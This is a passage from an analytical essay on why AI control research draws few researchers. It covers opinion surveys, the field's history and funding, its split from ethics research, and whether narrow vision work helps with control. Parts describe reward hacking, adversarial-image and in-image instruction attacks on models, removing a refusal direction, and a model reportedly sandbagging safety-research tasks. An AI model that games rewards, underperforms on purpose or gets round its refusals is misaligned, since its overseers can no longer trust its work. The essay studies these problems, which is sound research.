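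A further 39% in 2023 considered control research exactly as valuable as other problems in AI, which gave them no reason to take it up. In the model of the doctoral student, a control paper had to be worth twice as much as a vision paper before she would move. By that standard, most people who think control slightly more valuable would also stay where they are. Only 9% of respondents chose "much more valuable", up from 1.4% in 2016.

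The problem's difficulty makes moving even less attractive. In 2023, 57% of survey respondents thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 13% thought it was easier. Working on a harder problem usually means publishing fewer papers a year, which raises the break-even value again.

Slate Star Codex compared the 2016 respondents to people who agree that the money they spend on luxuries would do more good if they gave it to the poor, but keep buying luxuries. Giving the money away would take effort and make them look strange. The comparison is a little unfair to a student who would lose half her papers, but it explains how a large majority can accept an argument that hardly anyone acts on.

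### How much the surveys can show

Another survey seems to contradict these results. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that the "AI safety" focus on long-term, speculative risks did not represent the field.

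The two sets of answers are compatible, because someone who worries most about faked videos may still think control is an important problem. The AI Impacts surveys show a similar ranking when they offer a choice of worries. In 2023, the possibility that a powerful AI with badly set goals would cause a catastrophe came seventh out of eleven scenarios, well behind false information. People answer an open question with what they think of first, but when a question begins with Russell's argument, they respond after having it explained to them. Their answers to the open question are probably the better guide to what they will choose to work on.

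O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise AI Impacts, an organisation they describe as focused on existential risk, for asking respondents to put a probability on human extinction. They think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The criticism has some merit, because AI Impacts has itself found that small changes in wording can have enormous effects. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The criticism applies less to the questions about Russell's problem, which ask for a comparison with other research rather than a forecast.

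The question about safety research gives a broad range of examples, including work on making models easier to interpret, on public policy, and on long-term risks to humanity's existence. Half the respondents in 2023 also saw an example about bias, which made no difference to the results. The 70% who wanted society to give safety more priority were therefore endorsing safety research in this broad sense, and some of them may have had little interest in control.

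Nonresponse is a bigger worry, since 85% of those invited in 2023 didn't reply. AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited.

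AI Impacts' *FAQ* also reports that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similar. The median for the whole sample was the same, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure. The comparison doesn't cover the questions about the value of working on Russell's problem, where enthusiasts could have had more influence.

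The rival survey had a lower response rate, which O'Donovan and colleagues report as 7.6% and AI Impacts as about 4%. Both figures are correct, but the first counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, out of 99,516 invited, while the second counts only the 4,260 responses used in the analysis. The survey was available only in English and offered no payment.

No survey of opinions can show what people actually do. In 2023, 31% of AI Impacts' respondents thought work on Russell's problem more valuable than other work in AI, but safety of every kind made up only 1.5% of the papers at the three leading conferences that year. Non-response can't explain the whole gap. Suppose that nobody who ignored the invitation shared this opinion. The share among everyone invited would then be:

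31% × 15% ≈ 4.7%

That is still three times the share of papers. Delay explains part of the difference. A researcher who changed her mind in 2023 might not have published on safety until 2025, and by 2026 the share of papers had risen to 8.3%. Some respondents may also have thought that control research was valuable but that others would do it better. An expert on the geometry of images, for example, can want more control research and still be right to leave it to someone else.

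## How the control problem entered mainstream research

To work on the control problem, a researcher who agrees with Russell's argument also needs colleagues who take the subject seriously, a grant, a problem stated in terms her field already uses, and somewhere to publish. Control researchers gained these over about fifteen years, starting with a panel whose members mostly doubted there was much to worry about.

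### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the AAAI, commissioned its panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Dietterich, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, but not Russell or Bostrom. Ng later helped found the Google Brain research team, and Thrun had led Stanford's work on driverless cars.

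After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

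One of the panel's three groups considered the loss of control. Overall, the panel doubted that computers would set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term challenges. But the members also agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable. Much of today's control research would fit that description.

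The panel made the subject more respectable, even though it rejected the main reason for studying it. Six members had an hour to present the highlights at a leading conference that July, according to IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the origins of AI100, Stanford's long-running study of the field, to the panel. Dietterich could not have known about this more lasting result when he told GiveWell in April 2014 that the panel had produced little.

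According to Selman in *Intelligence Explosion*, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years after the panel, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. If he was right, progress on a narrow task made researchers pay more attention to the control of general AI, and the teams that cut the error rate on ImageNet may have done more for the subject than the panel did.

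### The open letter of 2015 and the grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Dietterich, by then president of the AAAI, signed it, as did Russell, Horvitz, Selman and thousands of others.

The letter was mild. It described the potential benefits of AI as huge, recommended research on avoiding the pitfalls, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The accompanying list of research priorities ranged from unemployment and the legal liability of driverless cars to the control of very capable systems. Someone could sign without believing that a machine would ever resist human control, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how many researchers were worried about control. But the letter made it harder to dismiss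 AI safety as a concern of outsiders.

Elon Musk pledged his $10 million within days. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from about 300 applications. The average grant was about $190,000, enough to pay a doctoral student for a few years. Some of the money went to work in economics, law and policy rather than control research. Still, researchers in ordinary university departments could now get paid to work on control before they had the technical framework that Russell thought public funders would demand.

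### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Machine learning researchers still lacked a framework for studying the control problem, and they could not run experiments on a superintelligent machine. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) offered problems that researchers could start on immediately. The paper focused on accidents, in which a system designed for a particular task does something harmful that nobody intended. The six researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that discussing extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation.

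They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets its reward for a tidy office by covering up the mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone when people rarely have time to answer its questions.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out a new way of mopping and puts the wet mop into an electrical socket.
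- **Distributional shift:** it learns to clean an office and then uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous.

The first of these shows how they turned a worry about advanced AI into a machine learning problem. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. (The numbers are invented, but the vase is from the paper.) The direct route takes 20 seconds and goes through the vase, while the detour takes 25 seconds:

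through the vase: 10 − (0.1 × 20) = 8.0 points

around the vase: 10 − (0.1 × 25) = 7.5 points

The robot breaks the vase to gain half a point because its designers forgot to include vases in the score. Russell's argument about highly capable machines has the same structure.

The designers could deduct points for broken vases, but the room also has sockets, walls and other people's laptops, and they can't list everything. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest version is:

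score = task points − λ × d(s_i, s_0)

Here s_0 is the state of the room at the start, s_i is its state now, *d* measures the difference between them, and λ is the number of points the robot loses per unit of difference. If a broken vase counts as one unit and λ is 2, breaking it brings the score down from 8.0 to 6.0. The robot now takes the detour. (Moving the box is also a change, but it costs the same on both routes.)

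This rule penalises every change, whoever makes it. If a woman leaves a cup of coffee on the desk, the robot loses points until it removes the cup, and it would score higher still by keeping her out. This is a small example of the control problem, because a rule meant to protect a vase has given a cleaning robot a reason to obstruct people.

A better rule compares what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened if it had done nothing:

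score = task points − λ × d(state if the robot acts, state if it does nothing)

The cup is now on the desk in both cases, so the robot receives no penalty for it. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. It is also hard to choose how to measure difference, because a spinning fan could count as no change or as constant change, depending on how the designers describe the room.

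Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for having too much influence, since a robot that never carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics can't spill it there. They looked at an existing measure called empowerment, which is based on how precisely an agent can determine its own future situation. By this measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of influence, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone, and the measure doesn't account for how many homes would lose power.

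None of these proposals solved the problem, but a doctoral student could now build a simulated room, try a new penalty and compare her score with someone else's, much as vision researchers did with ImageNet. This was a large gain because the subject had previously had nothing to measure.

The restatement also gave little attention to shutdown, though Amodei and colleagues called it an interesting problem in its own right. People can unplug a cleaning robot, but the control problem concerns systems that might be able to stop them. A penalty that works on a simple robot might fail on a system clever enough to find a loophole in it, so success in the simulated room would be weak evidence that the penalty would work on more capable machines. Amodei and colleagues did expect the five problems to become more important as AI improved, and two of them, reward hacking and scalable oversight, now matter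 a great deal for general-purpose models.

### Forums instead of journals

Researchers also needed somewhere to publish. In 2018, those working on bias and discrimination held the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, and those working on control got a website, the AI Alignment Forum. Safety papers became common at the main machine learning conferences only around 2024.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives several reasons why control researchers preferred to publish online. One was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences took about three months, which he likened to three years in the rest of the world. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, had heard less impressive reasons from researchers outside universities. Some already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, some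 didn't know how to write a machine learning paper, and others were too busy or didn't want to write one.

According to Krueger, most academics regarded the control problem as "very fringe" until quite recently, so a control researcher who submitted a paper risked getting a reviewer who thought the subject was silly. Publishing on the Alignment Forum instead didn't improve the subject's reputation. The forum shares its origins with LessWrong, a site that also hosts posts on transhumanism, and Krueger wrote that some established researchers had a very low opinion of the people there.

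### The criticism that a small network built the field

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that AI safety grew out of several overlapping communities. Many members were interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, or in longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues call the result an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

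Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading safety research on forums. She could do all this without meeting anyone whose job is to question the premises. A single rich donor can also expand this network very quickly. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave it large sums, then dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt.

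Ahmed was blunter on the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. She found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, but complained that they built on each other's forum posts without peer review. She also wanted the field's leading figures to say what society would lose in money, time and careers if they were wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the isolation has harmed the research. Transformer reports that language processing researchers are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability, who tend to reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. It also quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming AI models to the ape language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped that apes could use language read too much into what the apes did. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving,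 which is part of the network it criticises.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result, and found none. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations or remaining risks. Ten papers coded by one person can't establish much, and the pilot had no comparison group of ordinary machine learning papers, which might mention such checks just as rarely.

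The usual reply to the criticism is that nobody else would fund the work. Transformer says that American federal agencies have had little interest in alignment research, so organisations turned to donors who were already worried about advanced AI. This is a good defence for the early years. Russell had expected public funders to hold back, and only a handful of people might have worked on the subject if its supporters had waited for public money.

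The defence has weakened as other funders have arrived. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, through half a dozen national institutes and funding bodies, though the growth in private grants since then may well have reversed this. But Ahmed treats even a pool of about $20 million at the National Science Foundation, the funder Dietterich had hoped for, as a sign of the network's influence. A change of funder therefore wouldn't fully answer her objection, which is both that the money came from private donors and that the ideas are too speculative to deserve so much of it.

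A private donor can insist on outside review as easily as a government can, so the lack of other funders doesn't explain the lack of peer review either.

### A wider literature on safety

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the network has led people to equate AI safety with preventing human extinction, which may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and selected 383 of 2,783 candidate papers.

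Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest dealt with noise and outliers, such as training photographs with the wrong labels. The second largest covered a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, including systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of existing safety engineering for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

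On their view, a doctoral student who works on detecting pedestrians at night may already be a safety researcher. Counting her as one might make her more willing to talk to people who work on control, but it wouldn't increase the amount of control research. Their results suggest that the wide literature contains little of it, although they may have missed some because they left out the forums. They also searched for the word "robust", which statisticians use for any method that copes with bad data, so the search terms may have inflated the largest group.

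### Safety and ethics as separate fields

Researchers who study the harm AI does now, such as discrimination by a hiring program, usually call their field AI ethics. Some of them think safety research diverts money and attention from people AI is already hurting. Some safety researchers reply that demands for justice are too vague for an engineer to implement.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, then mapped who had written papers with whom. Their main result is a ratio:

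collaborations within the same group ÷ all collaborations = 83.1%

The two groups may still overlap. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, though a single paper that mentions both fairness and robustness could be enough to include an author in that share.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. They worry that contact between the fields depends on very few people. But most of this concentration comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors, since the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random. Their better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when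 the labels are random.

The two fields also rely on different evidence. In November 2026 Silva compared the abstracts of 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers from ten conferences. A paper could use several of these methods or kinds of evidence:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scores computed automatically | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| The inside of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
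| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Part of this gap follows from Silva's definitions, which placed most work on social bias in language models under ethics and did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. But they can hardly explain why safety researchers so rarely collect evidence from people. Their preference for automatic scores fits the way the subject entered machine learning, as a set of problems on which researchers could run experiments and compare results.

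The separation between safety and ethics research can hide the harm that safety measures do. Silva cites several papers that found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align models, harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers present these findings as ethics research. An engineer who builds such filters and reads only safety papers could easily miss the findings, since none of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions Black communities.

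The shortage of studies of people also matters for the control problem. Scalable oversight depends on whether a person can spot a mistake in work too long or difficult to check in full, and whether they can still do so when tired at the end of the day. An automatic score can't measure this, but only about 24 of the 2,182 safety papers included a study of people.

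## Whether work on narrow tasks helps with control

A doctoral student who stays in machine vision may help with the control problem even if she never thinks about it. Her work on detecting pedestrians could produce a method that others later use to build general systems. It could also expose a failure that general systems share, or give researchers a tool for studying those systems. If narrow research often does any of this, the small number of papers on control understates the field's contribution.

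### From image recognition to general-purpose models

AlexNet is the clearest case of work on a narrow task leading to general systems. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered this neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest. It could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Neural networks were decades old, but AlexNet won by so much that it showed many researchers that a large network with enough labelled examples and computing power could beat methods experts had designed by hand.

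Techniques from the contest later turned up in systems that had little to do with photographs. Very deep networks had been hard to train, and adding layers could even make them worse. In 2015 a team at Microsoft won with networks of up to 152 layers, after making a small change to each block of layers:

output = input + whatever the layers compute from the input

A block with nothing useful to add can now pass its input on unchanged. Two years later, researchers at Google used the same rule in the transformer, a type of network they designed for another narrow task, translation. OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next word of ordinary text. As these models grew, they became able to summarise, translate and answer questions without separate training for each job. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote its early papers on language models before leading its Superalignment team.

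AlexNet may not have been necessary. Neural networks were already improving speech recognition in 2012, and someone would probably have soon tried larger ones on images.

AlexNet also brought general systems closer, which is the bigger problem with counting it as a contribution to control. Suppose that, at the old pace, general systems were 30 years away and learning to control them would take 25. If a new method halves both figures, control researchers still finish two and a half years before general systems arrive. If it cuts the first to 10 years and the second only to 15, they finish five years after general systems arrive.

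Nobody knows the real figures, but capabilities research almost certainly gained more from these methods at first, because most of the people who adopted them wanted to make AI more capable and few people were publishing on safety. The methods did give control researchers real models to experiment on. Previously, they had to rely on thought experiments, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

### How a tiny change can fool a classifier

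Vision researchers made a more direct contribution when they discovered that a classifier can do very well on ordinary photographs and fail on others that look identical to a person. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to make one:

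x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- **x** is the original picture, written as a long list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel in each colour.
- **L** is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is.
- **∇L** is the gradient of the loss. For each number in the picture, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number goes up.
- **sign** keeps only the direction, +1 if raising the number makes the answer worse and −1 if lowering it does.
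- **ε** is the size of the change, which is the same for every number.
- **x'** is the altered picture.

Training adjusts the network to lower the loss on a picture, while the attack keeps the network fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

The best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network that had won the ImageNet contest that year, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The formula's pattern looked like coloured static, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then added the pattern to the photograph with ε set to 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. People still saw a panda, but GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

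Their explanation is that a great many tiny changes add up. Take a simple classifier that multiplies each of the *n* numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is *m*, the attack shifts the total by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. With an invented average weight of 0.01, the shift is large:

0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 10.5

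Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because about half of them would push the total up and half would push it down. If all the weights were equal in size, the typical shift would be:

0.007 × 0.01 × √150,000 ≈ 0.03

This is why a classifier can correctly classify a grainy photograph and still fail on one with changes that are much harder to see. GoogLeNet is more complicated than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave enough like one for the attack to work.

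In 2017, OpenAI recommended adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term. *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* (2017) showed that small changes to inputs also sharply reduced the performance of programs that learn to act by trial and error.

The connection with control is clearest when one model grades another's work. Training pushes the second model toward whatever the grader scores highly, much as an attacker looks for a picture that a classifier gets wrong. If the grader has weaknesses like GoogLeNet's, a sufficiently capable model may find them and get top scores for bad work, even if nobody intends it to.

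### How robust the models of 2025 and 2026 are

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which researchers alter pictures to fool the network during training and teach it the right labels for them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits, and its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Photographs have proved much harder. After twelve years of work on the panda problem, hardened classifiers still get about half of attacked ImageNet photographs wrong. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 classifiers that researchers had hardened against attack between 2018 and 2024. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories, the most robust one got 75.28% right under attack. On ImageNet the average was 46.69%. The hardened ImageNet classifiers were also about 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs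 than undefended networks of the same design. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a newer test, includes eleven hardened classifiers that got between 39% and 54% of attacked ImageNet photographs right.

General-purpose models have the same weakness. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misled ten leading models an average of 77.1% of the time by changing pictures in ways people could hardly see.

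Part of the weakness comes from machine vision. A general-purpose model that accepts pictures usually contains a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers the rest of the model can use. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) traces much of the vulnerability to this encoder and reports that hardening it makes the whole model more robust. Models with hardened encoders also produced much less toxic text when attackers used doctored pictures to provoke it. This is good evidence that vision research can make a general system safer. However, the encoders that helped most learned to resist attacks by training on large collections of pictures and text together, so work on pictures alone may not be enough.

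Pictures can also mislead a model when nobody is attacking it. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) slightly lightened or darkened pictures from science questions, trying up to 15 versions of each, and recorded whether any version changed the model's answer.

| Model | Correct on the original pictures | Answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
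| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

The last two are much smaller models that anyone can download. A single change in brightness would alter fewer answers than the table shows, since each model had up to 15 chances to change its answer.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, got similar results by moving pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one of these shifts changed GPT-4o's answer for 19% of the pictures. They also wrote instructions such as "Answer 'No'" across the pictures in red, and at least one of these changed the answer for 92%. An ImageNet classifier may misread a picture with writing on it, but it can't follow written instructions. General-purpose models are still sensitive to small shifts, as image classifiers were, and their ability to follow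 instructions has given them a new weakness.

### From reading image classifiers to reading language models

Interpretability also owes a lot to machine vision. The most cited interpretability paper that Toner and Acharya found is a 2014 study of image classifiers by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, which had more than twice as many citations as the next. Zeiler and Fergus traced the activity inside a network back to the parts of a picture that had caused it. Early layers responded to edges and corners, and later ones to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs.

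In 2020 Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and colleagues at OpenAI studied a network of the same design as the one that misclassified the panda as a gibbon. They showed that it recognised cars by combining detectors for windows at the top with detectors for wheels at the bottom. They also found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, including one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so labelling each neuron would not explain the network.

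Language models have the same problem. Researchers now often look for *features*, patterns of activity across many neurons that each correspond to a single idea. In 2024 Anthropic, where Olah had moved, extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or included a picture of it. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model identified itself as the bridge. The researchers were still looking for what made part of a network active, as in 2014, but their methods had changed and they could now check their answer by changing the activity.

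Jung and colleagues used a related method in 2026 to repair the answers that changes in brightness had altered. They compared a model's internal activity on the original and altered pictures and found eight directions that captured much of the difference. Then, whenever the model was unsure of its next word, they reduced its activity along those directions:

new activity = old activity − α × (the part of the old activity along the eight directions)

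Setting α to 1 removes that part completely. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered science questions, the method restored 64.5% of the answers that a change in brightness had altered. But it also changed about 12% of the answers that the brightness change had not affected, so it is far from a complete fix.

A tool like this could help a great deal with control. Jung and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's refusals of harmful requests depended on a single direction in its activity. Developers who know such a direction can monitor it while the model runs, but anyone with a copy of the model can also use it to turn off the refusals.

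Jung and colleagues had pairs of pictures that differed only in brightness, but someone looking for a hidden aim in a model doesn't have a copy of that model without the aim. Researchers can practise on models they have deliberately given hidden aims, but they can't be sure that an aim that arose by accident would look the same inside the model.

### What an image classifier cannot show

An ImageNet classifier receives a picture, produces 1,000 scores and stops. It carries nothing over to the next picture, so it can't make a plan. An agent that spends hours on a software project makes thousands of choices. Each may look harmless, so someone who checks them one at a time could miss their combined effect.

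A classifier also cannot recognize a test and behave well because of it. If it does worse on the street than in the laboratory, that is only because the pictures are different. A language model, however, may infer from the wording of a task that it is being evaluated. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on tasks presented as safety research. A classifier could not do this, because it has no information about what its labels are for.

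Work on narrow tasks also doesn't deal with systems that resist correction. When a classifier confuses wolves with huskies, engineers can retrain it, and it can't stop them. The control problem is largely about systems that could prevent such changes, so more research on image classifiers would not show whether a capable agent will accept a new instruction that conflicts with its old one.

These limits apply less to narrow systems that act. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program circled in a lagoon to hit the same three targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, even though its boat caught fire and crashed into others. It pursued a badly chosen goal over many steps without general intelligence. But it had no representation of being in a test or of people who might want to correct it.

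### Whether safety scores merely follow capability

Work on a safety test may add little if a bigger model scores better on it without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measures how often this happens. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

They gathered the scores of several dozen language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined them into one capability score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are the same, 0% that they are unrelated and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy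 on ImageNet.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises naturally confusing photographs | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Has the right amount of confidence in its answers | 20.1% |
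| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks in text | −28.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resists doctored photographs | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat what the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests mostly measured capability. MT-Bench is one of these, which fits with companies paying for training on human feedback anyway.

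The results for vision help to separate useful narrow work from the rest. Larger models will probably learn to handle naturally confusing photographs without research aimed at that problem, but doctored photographs are different. Among hardened classifiers, those that were better at ordinary photographs tended to be worse at resisting PGD, an attack that repeats a small version of the panda formula many times. GCG, which uses gradients to attack language models, gave a similar result. Calibration also followed the same pattern in vision as in language, and Ren and colleagues took this as a sign that safety research on one can be informative about the other.

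Jung and colleagues' 2026 results fit the distinction between accidental and deliberate changes. Their four models rank in the same order for accuracy and for stability under changes in brightness, so this kind of robustness seems to improve with capability, though four models are very few. Deliberate attacks still fooled most of the leading models that Nie and colleagues tested.

Ren and colleagues are less convincing on scalable oversight. They counted QuALITY as an oversight test because researchers use its questions in oversight experiments, such as debates between two models in which the judge may not have read the text. They are right that a higher score on these questions alone is no evidence of better oversight. More capable models answer the questions better, but that doesn't show whether the judge can tell when a model is wrong.

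The paper acknowledges that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is any good. The models it covers also date from 2024 or earlier, so some of the figures may have changed.

### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

All of this assumes that somebody will have to control a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that nobody needs to build one. He wrote the report at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed.

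Drexler's argument starts from the premise that people want AI to perform tasks. A translation system, for example, takes in a text, produces another text and stops. It might need to know a lot about chemistry, history and human psychology to translate superbly, but that knowledge doesn't give it any goal beyond the translation. Drexler calls such a system a service.

Developing a new AI system also consists of tasks, such as interpreting a client's request, suggesting a design and testing the result. AI services could take over these tasks one at a time. Clients would then request a new service when no existing one met their needs. Eventually the services together could do anything people wanted, including improving AI, although no single service would have open-ended goals or rewrite its own program. A general agent could do little more than these services and would be harder to control.

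Services have several safety advantages. Their makers can test each one thoroughly before release and give it only the information and resources its task requires. Services can check one another's work, while people keep the important decisions. If Drexler was right, research on narrow tasks can lead to general capability while avoiding much of the control problem. He still saw some danger, since malicious people could misuse the services or use them to build a dangerous agent.

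Companies have since built general-purpose models and turned them into agents. One reason is that a single model trained on a wide range of text learned thousands of tasks at once, so nobody had to build a service for each. Another is that people value the convenience of handing over a whole job more than Drexler expected. Someone organising a conference would rather have one agent book the hall, chase the speakers and cut the catering order when people drop out than carry messages between five services.

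Parts of his forecast have held up better. He expected AI to take over AI research piece by piece, which is now happening at Anthropic. He also distinguished a system's knowledge from its goals, so a general-purpose model can still act as one of his services if it gets a limited task and stops when the task is done.

Using such models to check one another is less reassuring, because they may make the same mistakes. In the brightness experiment, 41 questions tripped up GPT-5.5, and 31 of these also tripped up Qwen3-VL-8B. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been about 20:

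41 × 47.6% ≈ 20

Some questions may simply be harder for every model, but a checker that fails on the same hard questions is still a poor checker.

Drexler offered his model partly as a description of how AI was developing and partly as advice. The description now fits only some of what companies do, but they could still follow the advice by giving a general-purpose model one task at a time, with limited access and no memory of earlier tasks. Researchers would then have to test whether those limits hold against a model capable enough to look for a way around them, which they can't do by studying an image classifier.

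## Whether a small share amounts to neglect

If research on narrow tasks can't replace control research, it matters how much control research there should be. In March 2026 Olson wrote that the people trying to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A headcount alone can't establish the fourth proposition, because that also requires some idea of how much effort the control problem warrants.

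Donors face the same difficulty when they compare causes. Many of them look for problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this into arithmetic. (80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good.) Three quantities multiply to give the good that one extra person does:

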